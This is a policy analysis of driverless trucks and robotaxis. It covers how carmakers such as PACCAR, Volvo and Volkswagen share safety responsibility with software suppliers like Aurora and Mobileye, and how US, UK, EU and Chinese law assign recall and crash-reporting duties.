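PACCAR was well placed to judge its own parts. A prototype can pass every test and still not be ready, because the factory may make later copies slightly differently or vibration and cold may wear the part out after a year. The company that designed the part is likely to know which of those risks remain.

Aurora's published numbers don't resolve this concern. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 successful activations in a row, on parts like the ones in the trucks, to show with 95% confidence that a backup fails no more than once in 1,000 times. Aurora may have done this, but Urmson's figure of 2.7 million covers the whole safety case, with no separate number for the prototype parts. The 6,000 miles on the road added almost no evidence, since they amount to about 100 hours of driving. At the failure rate in the example, the chance that the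 main steering motor would fail in that time and the backup would have to take over was only 1 in 1,000.

PACCAR also had less reason than Aurora to hurry. Aurora owned the trucks, earned the freight revenue and had promised investors a launch. A crash caused by a failed part would have damaged PACCAR's name and might have led to a recall. These incentives could have made PACCAR too cautious, but they also made it a useful check on Aurora. Waymo, by contrast, decided for itself when its cars were ready to return to the freeway.

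However, two trucks posed little risk even if the backup was poor. PACCAR could have accepted the launch on the condition that Aurora kept the fleet small until the final parts were ready. PACCAR also hasn't said which parts were involved, so an outsider can't tell whether it was worried mainly about engineering, lawsuits or publicity.

Moving the observer to the front seat was also a doubtful remedy. If Aurora's description is right and the observer never touched the controls while the truck was moving, the change of seat could not make up for a failed steering motor. If the observer could take over, they would have had to notice the failure and react within seconds, perhaps after months of uneventful trips. The Tempe crash showed that a human monitor can fail to do this, with serious consequences. PACCAR's concern was reasonable, but the observer would have given much less protection than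 finished parts.

### How Aurora found another truck

Aurora began preparing an alternative within months. In October 2025, it said it was testing on a closed track trucks based on the LT Series from International Motors, part of the Traton Group. It said it would run them without a "partner-requested observer" once it had closed a safety case for them (Aurora, 2025). FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* described an arrangement in which Aurora was responsible for all the changes needed for driverless operation.

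Aurora buys the trucks and has the engineering company Roush fit them with backup systems, sensors and computers. The new fleet started work between Dallas and Houston on July 22, 2026, with nobody behind the wheel. An Aurora employee may still ride in the back seat on some trips to help with breakdowns. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), Aurora says these employees neither drive the truck nor observe how it performs.

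PACCAR did not change its position. Six days after the launch, its chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). As an exception, the article notes that Peterbilt trucks with a driving system from Kodiak, another software supplier, already run without anyone in the cab on private roads in the oil fields of Texas and New Mexico. That exception is consistent with a concern about the public, since a truck that loses its steering on a private road is less likely to hit a passenger car.

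The day after Feight's remarks, Aurora said it was operating about 25 trucks, including a handful of the new Internationals. It planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, all from International or Volvo, and to phase out the Peterbilts.

### What the carmaker's veto was worth

PACCAR's objection kept a person in the front seat for 14 months. The legal basis for the objection is unclear because the companies have not published their contract, Aurora owned the trucks, and Urmson described only a request from PACCAR. Aurora probably complied because it wanted PACCAR to build self-driving trucks for it later. Mobileye had much less influence over Tesla, which was already developing a replacement for Mobileye's technology.

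PACCAR's objection caused only part of the delay. Urmson told investors in July 2026 that Aurora couldn't have supplied enough trucks in 2025 anyway, because of the limits of its older hardware and the work of fitting its system to a new truck. But the objection made Aurora's old trucks less useful, so the company had to buy new ones, pay Roush to convert them and build another safety case. In effect, PACCAR could delay driverless operation and make it more expensive, but could not prevent it.

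Outsiders can't tell whether the change of truck made the service safer, because they can't examine the parts involved. Roush's backup systems may be more mature than PACCAR's prototypes were. Roush may also have less reason to object, because it works for Aurora. International has not announced any role in deciding when its trucks can drive themselves, so the job of vouching for the backup steering and brakes has moved from a carmaker with its own reputation at stake to Aurora and Roush.

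An outside review can partly replace the carmaker's judgment. Lockridge reported that the safety consultancy Edge Case had reviewed Aurora's safety case. According to Aurora, Edge Case found it well structured, in line with good industry practice and actively maintained. A safety case could have all these qualities and still rest on too few tests of a particular steering motor. PACCAR, whose objection concerned specific parts, could catch a problem that a review of the overall argument might miss.

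PACCAR will have more influence if Aurora wants to grow much larger. Roush is setting up initial capacity for 1,000 trucks a year. Aurora's next generation of hardware, which the supplier Aumovio plans to start making in the second half of 2027, is meant for tens of thousands of trucks. Aurora and PACCAR are working out how to install it on PACCAR's own assembly lines. No contractor can easily replace those lines, and PACCAR could refuse to install the hardware until it is satisfied with the backup parts.

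The two companies could also agree in advance this time on what must happen before the driver leaves. An interface agreement could list the parts that must be final by then, the tests those parts must pass and who reviews the results. PACCAR would then have to justify any later objection, and Aurora would know what evidence would resolve it.

### Volvo as both carmaker and customer

Aurora's other manufacturing partner is Volvo Group, a truck maker separate from the Volvo that built Uber's test cars. Volvo Group installs Aurora's system in its VNL Autonomous truck on its own production line in Virginia. Its subsidiary Volvo Autonomous Solutions sells freight transport with these trucks, so Aurora treats Volvo Group as a customer as well as a supplier.

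In 2025, a Volvo spokesperson told Axios that the company would remove the safety driver only after evaluating "all factors". In May and June 2026, it began hauling freight for two customers with the new trucks. It plans to start driverless operation in the first quarter of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Volvo expects to have more than 300 driverless trucks by the end of that year.

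Aurora can't get around a Volvo objection by changing trucks, because Volvo also controls the service. Building the truck in its factory lets Volvo design the backup parts into the vehicle and test them like any other production part. But Volvo has more to gain from a launch than PACCAR did. It projects $3 billion in revenue from self-driving vehicles within five years, so each month with a safety driver on board costs it money too. Volvo would therefore be better informed than an outsider when approving a launch, but less independent than PACCAR was when it objected.

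### Volkswagen's van and Mobileye's driving system

Volkswagen goes further, handling nearly everything except the driving system and the sale of rides. Mobileye supplies the driving system for the self-driving ID. Buzz. It has 13 cameras, five radars and nine lidar units, according to SAE Media's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* (2025). Its four main processors are split between two separate computers. If one computer burns out, the other can pull the van over, but only if Volkswagen's steering, brakes and power supply still respond.

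Volkswagen fits Mobileye's equipment on the same assembly line as the ordinary ID. Buzz, which gives Volkswagen an early say in the design. If Mobileye needs a second steering motor, Volkswagen can refuse, redesign the van or set a date for the finished part long before anyone plans a launch. PACCAR made its objection public only through Aurora, after the trucks were on the road.

In Europe, unlike in the United States, Volkswagen has to obtain type approval before it can remove the safety driver. Mobileye's communications chief, Dan Galves, told SAE Media in 2025 that this would probably take most of 2026. The approval authority can therefore also block the removal, and Volkswagen, as the applicant, has to gather the evidence from Mobileye.

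California has to issue the permits, but Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA America runs the tests and decides when to apply. Mobileye has to supply most of the evidence about how the van drives, and Volkswagen supplies the evidence about the vehicle. Uber can decline to offer the rides. The contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether Mobileye or MOIA could stop a driverless launch that the other wanted.

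The American program is behind its earlier schedule. In late 2025, Mobileye was preparing to remove safety drivers from its first US robotaxi fleet in the first half of 2026, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*. In June 2026, TechTime still described the vans as being in pilot programs, and named Orlando as the first American city due to get a commercial service. Volkswagen Group (2026) planned to test more than 100 vans in Los Angeles with human operators on board, and to offer rides there through Uber in late 2026. Uber passengers could therefore ride in these vans well before the human operators leave.

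| Vehicle | Software supplier | Who runs the service | Carmaker's say over the safety driver | Plans and status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterbilt (PACCAR) | Aurora | Aurora | Asked for an observer in front, and Aurora complied | Aurora is phasing it out |
| International LT | Aurora | Aurora | None announced | Nobody behind the wheel since July |
| Volvo VNL Autonomous | Aurora | Volvo Autonomous Solutions | Volvo also runs the service | Driverless start planned for early 2027 |
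| Volkswagen ID. Buzz, Los Angeles | Mobileye | MOIA America, with Uber | Volkswagen's subsidiary runs the tests | Human operators on board during testing |

Volkswagen could also change suppliers, as the *Der Spiegel* report about Wayve suggests it might. That would not quickly resolve a disagreement with Mobileye, because Volkswagen would need new evidence about how the van drives and probably another examination by the European authority. It could keep much of its evidence about the brakes and steering if the new system used them in the same way. Aurora, by contrast, kept its driving software and changed trucks. It could reuse much of what it knew about the software, but had to show that the new truck could support it.

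### What changes when Mobileye runs its own robotaxis

Mobileye's plan to run robotaxis would give it the control it lacked with Tesla. On June 16, 2026, it announced that it would go beyond supplying technology and operate its own service in an American city from 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye announces plans for a vertically integrated Robotaxi service* (2026). It plans to start with about 100 vehicles and reach roughly 17,000 within five years. Moovit, a travel app company, will provide the booking and fleet management software.

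As the operator, Mobileye could set the operating conditions and enforce them in software. It could keep the safety driver until it was satisfied, subject to the state's rules, and take every vehicle off the road after a worrying event. It would also learn what depot workers find and what passengers complain about without relying on a customer to pass it on. It could try a software release on its own fleet before sending it to Volkswagen, though results from a different vehicle would only partly apply to the ID. Buzz.

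By running a service, Mobileye would also learn how much its own assumptions of use cost to follow. A supplier can require operators to inspect every sensor daily without paying for the inspections. An operator has to find the staff, and may discover that the rule is impractical or misses a common kind of damage. Mobileye could then write better instructions for its customers.

The first fleet would provide limited evidence of safety. If 100 vehicles each drive 50,000 miles a year, together they cover 5 million miles. A year without a fatal crash would show only that the fatal crash rate is probably below 60 per 100 million miles, which is about 50 times the national rate of traffic deaths.

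The larger fleet would expose Mobileye to much more harm. At the same mileage per vehicle, 17,000 vehicles would cover 850 million miles a year. With human drivers, roughly ten people die over that distance. Even if Mobileye's system cut the figure by 80%, it should still expect about two deaths a year. As an operator, Mobileye could no longer respond to a crash by pointing out that its customer had ignored a warning, as it did when it supplied Tesla. It would also have to deal directly with the passengers, the police and the state that issued its permit.

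A serious crash could also hurt Mobileye's main business. Mobileye's technology is in more than 230 million vehicles, though most have driver assistance rather than a driving system. Customers that use the same driving system would want to know whether their vehicles had the same fault. Mobileye would have a strong reason to investigate quickly, but also a reason to describe the fault as narrowly as possible.

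Mobileye's customers may also become more guarded. Mobileye (2026) describes its robotaxi service as a complement to its work with carmakers and transport companies. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the service also puts Mobileye in competition with the carmakers that buy its driving system. MOIA might hesitate to tell Mobileye where its vans struggle or how it runs its depots, because Mobileye could open a rival service in the same city. But Mobileye needs some of this information to keep the ID. Buzz safe. The contract could limit the information's use to safety work, but MOIA would struggle to check that Mobileye complied.

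Mobileye does not build cars, so even under the plan it calls vertically integrated, it will need a carmaker to supply the brakes, steering and backup power, and to tell it when those parts change. That carmaker could ask for a person in the driver's seat, unless Mobileye has a contractor convert ordinary vehicles, as Aurora did with Roush.

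## Whom does the law make answerable for the driving system?

Being answerable for a driving system here means having to convince a regulator that the vehicle is safe and having to fix it if it isn't. Crash reports and compensation follow separate rules. In the United States, who is answerable depends largely on who installed the driving system and when. Under a British law that is not yet fully in force, each type of self-driving vehicle will need one company that has agreed to be answerable for it. Germany and the European Union hold the manufacturer answerable, but German law also gives duties to the vehicle's keeper and to a human supervisor. In China, the carmaker is mainly answerable.

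### United States: vehicle makers and equipment makers

Federal vehicle safety law places its duties on manufacturers of vehicles and vehicle equipment, who certify their own products. No federal standard yet covers how well a driving system drives, so a software supplier has nothing to certify on that point. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, though these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance. But NHTSA said that whether they brake when they should is "an independent question," according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

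Companies can also disagree with NHTSA about what the existing standards require. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards because its vehicle has no manual controls, and received approval in the summer of 2026. Techdirt reported in September that Tesla had put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through that process, and that NHTSA had opened an investigation.

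Recall law covers more than certification does, because a product can have a safety defect without violating any standard. In 2016, NHTSA took the position that vehicle software is motor vehicle equipment, even if a company sells it separately from the car. That October, it demanded safety information from comma.ai, a start-up that planned to sell a driver assistance kit for existing cars, and the company canceled the product. NHTSA can therefore investigate a software supplier directly. In May 2026, it opened an investigation into Avride's driving system after crashes in Texas that involved how the system changed lanes and responded to other vehicles or to stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

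Who must carry out a recall depends on whether the part was in the car when its first buyer took delivery. If it was, it is original equipment, and the law treats the carmaker as its manufacturer. Anything added later is replacement equipment, even if it replaces nothing, and the company that made it must recall it. Under NHTSA's rules, if only one carmaker uses a piece of original equipment, either the carmaker or the supplier can file the recall for both. If several carmakers use it, the supplier must report the defective part and each carmaker must report its own vehicles.

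This probably explains why Waymo could name itself as the manufacturer in its 2026 recalls and leave Jaguar out, since Waymo adds its driving system to cars it has already bought. Volkswagen installs Mobileye's equipment on its own assembly line, so in the United States it would ordinarily count as the manufacturer of Mobileye's system. The Lucid robotaxi is harder to classify because Lucid installs the hardware in the factory, but Nuro's software arrives later, when Uber commissions the car. If that software is defective, Lucid and Nuro could each argue that the other has to file the recall.

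Software updates cause a similar problem. A carmaker may deliver a car with a sound driving system, and a year later the software supplier may send it a faulty update. The law was written when a car's parts changed only if somebody replaced them, and it doesn't clearly settle whether the update is part of the original equipment or a new product of the supplier.

### California's permits

States decide who may operate a self-driving car on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. The applicant is the "manufacturer". State law defines this as the carmaker if it built the car with self-driving technology, or whoever installed the technology later.

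In practice, companies have some choice about who applies for a permit. Nuro holds the driverless testing permit for the Lucid robotaxi, although Lucid fits the hardware. MOIA America, a Volkswagen subsidiary, needs the deployment permit for the Volkswagen van in Los Angeles, rather than Mobileye. So a software supplier is answerable to the state for the first vehicle, and a carmaker's subsidiary is answerable for the second.

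An applicant for a California deployment permit must describe the conditions in which the car will operate and certify that it can't drive itself outside them. The company therefore has to build these limits into the vehicle, whereas Tesla could leave most of Autopilot's limits to the manual. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

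The DMV can suspend or restrict a permit without first proving that the car has a defect under federal law. That makes a permit a faster tool than a recall, as the DMV showed when it took Waymo off the freeways in November 2026. But the DMV's power covers only one state, and other states have chosen differently. A 2017 Texas law, for example, treated the owner of the driving system as the car's operator under traffic law.

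### American proposals to require a safety case

As of early December 2026, no federal law or rule required a company to have a safety case for its driving system. NHTSA considered a voluntary program in which companies would accept more oversight, but withdrew it in June. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates objected that a voluntary program would not be comprehensive enough.

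NHTSA plans a rule on how well driving systems drive. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes tests of specific driving skills that would be "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The rule was still at its earliest stage, with a first request for comments planned for October 2026. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison said that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

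This kind of certainty suits self-certification, because a company can run the test and see the result. It is harder to achieve with a safety case, since reasonable engineers can disagree about whether its argument is convincing. But a fixed set of tests would miss many of the situations that a safety case has to cover, and a developer could tune its software to pass the tests.

The main bill in Congress is the SELF DRIVE Act, the third version of a bill by that name according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. As introduced in February, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar anyone from selling a driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless its manufacturer had a safety case. The safety case would have to support the conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable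 risk. It would also have to describe the brakes, steering, computers and backups, and how the driving system fits into the vehicle, so neither the carmaker nor the software supplier could write all of it alone.

The bill is less clear about whether both of them need a safety case in the long run. It requires NHTSA to issue a permanent standard by September 30, 2027, for makers of equipped vehicles and for makers of driving systems meant for vehicles that did not originally have one. The second group would include a company like Waymo. A supplier like Mobileye, whose system carmakers install at the factory, might not need a separate safety case once the permanent standard replaced any conflicting rules. The standard would also require a safety case for each version of the driving system, so a company that released new software every month might have to revise its safety case just as often.

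Companies would not have to send the safety case to NHTSA unless the agency asked. Brooks (2026), of the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, criticized an earlier draft for allowing commercial use without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". Smart Cities Dive reported that Brooks also objected to the lack of routine submission. Letting companies keep safety cases on file would spare NHTSA from reviewing hundreds of documents, and companies would have some reason to write them carefully because the agency might ask for them. But NHTSA would probably request them mostly after something had gone wrong.

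The bill also covers disabling a car's safety features, as Uber did with Volvo's City Safety. Current law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment that a federal standard requires. The bill would let a manufacturer switch off features meant for a human driver while the driving system is in control, provided it has a safety case. This exception would not have applied to City Safety in 2018, because no federal standard then required automatic emergency braking.

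States could no longer ban the sale of a driving system whose maker had a safety case, but they would keep authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration and insurance. The text does not mention permits to operate driverless cars. A company in Waymo's position could argue that barring its cars from freeways partly bans its product, and California could answer that it was enforcing traffic safety.

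A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on February 10 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). The full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement by June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

A bill on self-driving trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, had much broader support, and the House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May. Peters and colleagues explain that it would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a self-driving truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also require a person on board when the truck carries hazardous materials that need warning signs. But the full House had not voted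 on the bill by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, although the Democrat expected to lead the transportation committee wants to use the truck bill as a starting point.

### United Kingdom: a company that volunteers to answer

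Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a vehicle before it can legally drive itself in Great Britain, and the authorization must name an authorised self-driving entity. This company has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle keeps meeting the legal test of driving itself safely and lawfully. The Act doesn't require it to be the carmaker. The Law Commissions, the official advisers whose 2022 report the Act builds on, expected that it might be either a carmaker or a software developer.

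The government must be satisfied that the company is of good repute, has sound finances and is capable of doing the job. These checks are meant to prevent partners from putting forward a shell company with no engineers or money. If the vehicle later drives badly, the government can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend the authorization. The company and its senior managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information.

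A second company may have duties. For journeys without a responsible person on board, which the Act calls "no-user-in-charge" journeys, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. It has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey, such as the car stopping across a junction. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo might. In a partnership like Nuro and Uber's, the software supplier could be the authorised entity and the fleet operator could hold the licence.

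If someone on board is ready to take over, that person is generally not guilty of offenses arising from how the vehicle drives itself. They are still responsible for things like insurance, and for driving after a proper request to take over. The Act also restricts companies from marketing a vehicle as self-driving without authorization. Mobileye had made a similar complaint about Tesla's marketing.

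The safety principles behind the legal test must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The American truck bill compares the vehicle with a human-driven one. If regulators take that to mean an average human-driven vehicle, the bill sets a lower standard, because the average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep.

Much of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a permit scheme for small passenger services without safety drivers to spring 2026. On that timetable, companies can run pilots under permits before any of them becomes an authorised self-driving entity. So nobody will know for some time how the government will treat an entity whose supplier caused the fault.

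### Germany and the European Union: manufacturer, keeper and supervisor

Germany changed its road traffic law in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in regular service within approved areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area where it will run. The law divides the continuing duties among three parties:

- **The manufacturer** declares that the vehicle meets the legal requirements. It must assess the vehicle's risks, protect its electronics from attack throughout its life, provide a manual and offer training to the people who will run it.
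- **The keeper**, usually the fleet operator, maintains the vehicle and makes sure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks. Its staff must also check the vehicle each day before it goes into service.
- **The technical supervisor** is a qualified person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve maneuvers that it proposes. The supervisor must also contact the passengers if the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop.

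The supervisor doesn't have to watch every vehicle continuously. The vehicle must detect when it reaches its limits, stop safely if necessary and request help. The supervisor's job is more realistic than the one Uber gave its safety driver in Tempe, but it depends on the driving system detecting that something is wrong.

The software supplier isn't on this list. It can become the manufacturer by applying for approval itself. Otherwise, its duties come from its contract with the carmaker. EU law defines the manufacturer as whoever takes responsibility for all aspects of a vehicle's approval, even if that company did not take part in every stage of design and construction. Volkswagen can therefore be the manufacturer of the self-driving ID. Buzz without having written its driving software.

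EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. They audit the company's safety management, examine its safety argument and supporting evidence, and check the results with tests on a track and on public roads. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Member countries keep their own rules on where and how the vehicles may operate, so the German keeper and supervisor still have duties after EU approval.

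The regulation covers suppliers only through the manufacturer, which must have suitable arrangements, such as contracts and clear interfaces, to ensure that its suppliers manage safety to the same standard. The approval authority therefore also reviews the interface agreement. If Volkswagen could not explain how it would learn about a change in Mobileye's software, the authority could refuse to approve the van.

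Approval rules also cover software updates. Under a UN regulation that the EU applies, the manufacturer must determine before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved a Global Technical Regulation on driving systems and changed about 90 other regulations to account for driverless vehicles, according to Covington. The United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK all supported the new regulation. It doesn't bind American companies unless NHTSA writes its own rule, which could take years. UN experts also drafted a parallel regulation for countries that use type approval. Both drafts asked the manufacturer for a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring on the road, so they rely on a single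 company, as the EU does.

### China: the carmaker first

China has put the main responsibility for self-driving vehicles on carmakers. Under a pilot program that four ministries announced in November 2023, a carmaker applies together with the company that will use the vehicles. The carmaker is responsible for the product's safety, and the company using the vehicles is responsible for operating them safely. The industry ministry had already barred carmakers in 2021 from adding or changing self-driving functions through online updates without its approval. A software supplier such as Huawei, which sells driving software to several brands, therefore deals with the approval system largely through the carmakers it supplies. A carmaker is still responsible for an unsafe car when the supplier's code is at fault, but it can try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

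### One faulty update in each system

Suppose company A builds a robotaxi, B supplies its driving software and C runs the fleet. B releases an update that shortens the time its software waits for A's brake controller to confirm a command. On cold mornings the confirmation takes slightly longer than the new wait, though still within A's specification. The software registers a brake failure and stops the car in its lane. C's staff see robotaxis stopping in traffic for no apparent reason.

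| Legal system | Check before the update | Who must fix the fault | Duties of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None by a regulator | A, B or both, depending on who fitted the system and which other carmakers use it | No recall duty as operator |
| California | Only if the change affects the permit's terms | The permit holder, A or B | Must keep to the permit's limits |
| United Kingdom, once the Act is in force | Depends on the terms of the authorization | The authorised self-driving entity, A or B | As licensed operator, detects the stops and responds |
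| Germany and EU | A decides whether the update affects the approval | A, if it holds the approval | Maintains the cars and provides the technical supervisor |
| China | The ministry, for changes to self-driving functions | A | Answers for safe operation |

In the United States, B could release the update without asking anyone. If B had converted the cars after buying them from A, B would clearly have to file the recall. If A had installed B's system in its factory and no other carmaker used the system, either company could file. This is convenient if they agree on the cause. But B may blame a slow brake controller while A blames software that doesn't wait long enough for the brakes to respond, and each may wait for the other to file. NHTSA can order a recall if neither acts, but first it has to learn about the stops and investigate.

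Under the British system, the regulator doesn't have to settle that argument before acting. If A is the authorised entity, it must get the cars driving safely again, even if it thinks B is entirely to blame. Meanwhile, C must deal with any cars that block the road. The government could suspend the authorization while the companies work out the cause.

The German and EU system gives A a chance to catch the fault before release. A knows how its brake controller behaves in the cold, so if B tells A that the waiting time has changed, A's engineers might realize what will happen. If B describes the update only as "improved fault detection", A could easily decide that the update needs no new approval. C's technical supervisor could then contact the passengers and take the stopped car out of service, but couldn't tell from a remote screen that the brakes were fine.

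China's approval requirement would make it harder to release the update unnoticed. But an official reviewing the change would rely on the same description that B gave A.

### Should one company answer for everything?

The case for naming one company is strongest when, as here, a fault arises even though both parts meet their specifications. A regulator that has to find the defective part before it can act may spend months on a question without a clear answer. If one company must answer for the whole vehicle, the regulator can demand a repair at once and leave the companies to argue about who pays. That company also has a reason to ask its suppliers for information before it accepts the role. Tesla and Mobileye could each blame the other's decisions, and no rule required either company to show that the complete system was safe within limits that drivers would follow.

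The objection is that the company may be answerable for parts it can't examine. A carmaker can test a neural network from the outside, but it may lack the training data, source code or skills to find out why the network misses certain pedestrians. It may also lack the bargaining power to get the data and code from its supplier. A small carmaker that buys from Mobileye could accept legal responsibility simply because it has no other supplier, while Mobileye has other customers.

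Even a large carmaker that is answerable for its cars can be deceived by a supplier. Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal at the people in the car. It gave carmakers false test data for years, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States. The carmakers were deceived even though they had far more experience with airbags than most of them have with driving software.

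A supplier may also be the only company that can see a pattern. Suppose five carmakers use B's software, each has 400 cars that drive 3,000 hours a year apiece, and a fault occurs once in a million hours. Each carmaker should expect 1.2 cases a year. A given carmaker has about a 66% chance of seeing one case or none, and it could easily dismiss a single case as a freak event. B should expect six cases across all the fleets, with only about a 2% chance of one or none. But B can see the pattern only if its customers tell it about their cases, and the public benefits only if B has to tell somebody else.

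The American rule for parts that several carmakers use suits this problem better than a system that deals only with the named company. It requires the supplier to report a defective part to the regulator, so no single carmaker has to discover that its rivals have the same fault. But the duty begins only when somebody has decided that there is a defect, so the supplier doesn't have to explain a new software release to the carmaker beforehand.

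The two approaches can be combined. A regulator could name one company to answer for the whole vehicle and still require suppliers of safety-critical software to report faults directly. It could refuse approval unless the named company has a contractual right to the information it needs, much as the EU rule on supplier arrangements allows. The regulator could also itself examine a supplier's confidential evidence when the supplier has a good reason not to show it to a customer that is also a competitor.

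It also matters which company takes the role. A carmaker that can't block B's updates would be a poor choice, because it would learn about each change only after the cars had it. B would be a better choice if it can restrict or stop the cars remotely, but it would still need A to tell it about new brake parts. In the United States, PACCAR persuaded Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat, though there is no public sign that it had a legal right to insist. If the law had made PACCAR answerable for those trucks, it could have refused to approve driverless operation, and Aurora would have had to show PACCAR the evidence for the prototype parts or find another truck sooner.

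## Who reports a crash when several companies share the car?

In the United States, each company named in the Standing General Order must report certain crashes involving its vehicles or equipment, or make sure another named company has done so. One report is usually enough, unless a second company has materially different information. This avoids duplicate reports, but the order doesn't require the companies to tell each other what they know, and none of them has to report a crash it hasn't heard about.

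### Who is named

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order, which numbered 106 in May 2026. Private owners have no duties under it.

A carmaker is responsible for reporting crashes of vehicles it built, imported or operates, if they have a driving system or Level 2 driver assistance. An equipment maker is responsible for any such vehicle that contains its equipment, and software counts as equipment. An operator is responsible for the vehicles it runs that have a driving system. Lucid, Nuro and Nvidia are on the list, so all three could be responsible for reporting a crash of the Lucid robotaxi, whoever runs the fleet. Jaguar Land Rover is also on the list and, under the order's definitions, shares responsibility for reporting crashes of Waymo's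 Jaguars, even though Waymo alone handles recalls of the driving system.

A depot contractor that NHTSA hasn't named has no duty to report, even if its staff are the first to find a dent.

### What they have to report, and when

A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The robotaxi doesn't have to touch anything. For example, a robotaxi might brake suddenly and make the car behind swerve into a wall. That counts if the robotaxi contributed to the impact or allegedly did.

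A crash must be reported only if the driving system or driver assistance was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. An attempt to switch it on also counts, even if it failed. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back, or the driver took over, just before impact.

The deadline depends on the harm and the kind of system:

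| Result of the crash | Driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
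| Less damage, but the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the following month | No report |

Harm to anyone in the crash counts. Under the current order, Waymo would have to report a crash like the fatal one in San Francisco in January 2025, even though its own car was empty and standing still. It would not have to report a crash in which a driver backs into a parked robotaxi and leaves a $300 scratch.

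The five days are calendar days, counted from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source and in any form, such as a passenger's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company can't wait to report until it has checked the facts. If it later learns new information about certain items, such as the severity of an injury, it must update a five-day report by the 15th of the following month.

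NHTSA publishes most of what companies submit, but companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

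The order does not cover dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision, so Waymo's cars could drive into closed freeway lanes without triggering a crash report, as long as they hit nothing and nobody blamed them for another vehicle's crash.

### One crash, three companies

Suppose a software supplier, a carmaker and a fleet operator share a robotaxi, and NHTSA has named all three in the order. On June 3, the robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow. The car behind swerves and hits a parked van, but nothing touches the robotaxi. The companies learn about this gradually:

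| Date | What a company learns | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | The supplier receives an automatic log of a hard stop, with no sign of an impact | Nothing yet |
| June 5 | The van's owner calls the operator, blames the robotaxi and estimates the damage at $3,000 | The operator must report by July 15 |
| June 9 | A lawyer tells the operator that an ambulance took the other driver to the hospital for treatment | The operator must now report by June 14, even if that is a Sunday |
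| June 10 | The operator asks the supplier about the stop, and the supplier's recordings show that the software braked for a shadow | The supplier must report by June 15, because it knows something materially different |
| June 16 | The operator sends the carmaker a copy of its report | Nothing, because the carmaker has no other information |
| June 22 | The carmaker discovers that the brakes slowed the car harder than the software had requested | The carmaker must report by June 27 |

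If its recordings had added nothing, the supplier could have relied on the operator's report, but it would have had to confirm that the operator had filed one. If each company assumes that another will report and none does, every company with notice of the crash has broken the order.

The supplier might also argue on June 10 that it has nothing materially different to add, because the operator has already reported the hard stop. The order doesn't define "materially different." The better reading is that the supplier must report, since NHTSA is looking for defects and braking for a shadow may well be one. A company worried about lawsuits could still be tempted to read the term narrowly and not report.

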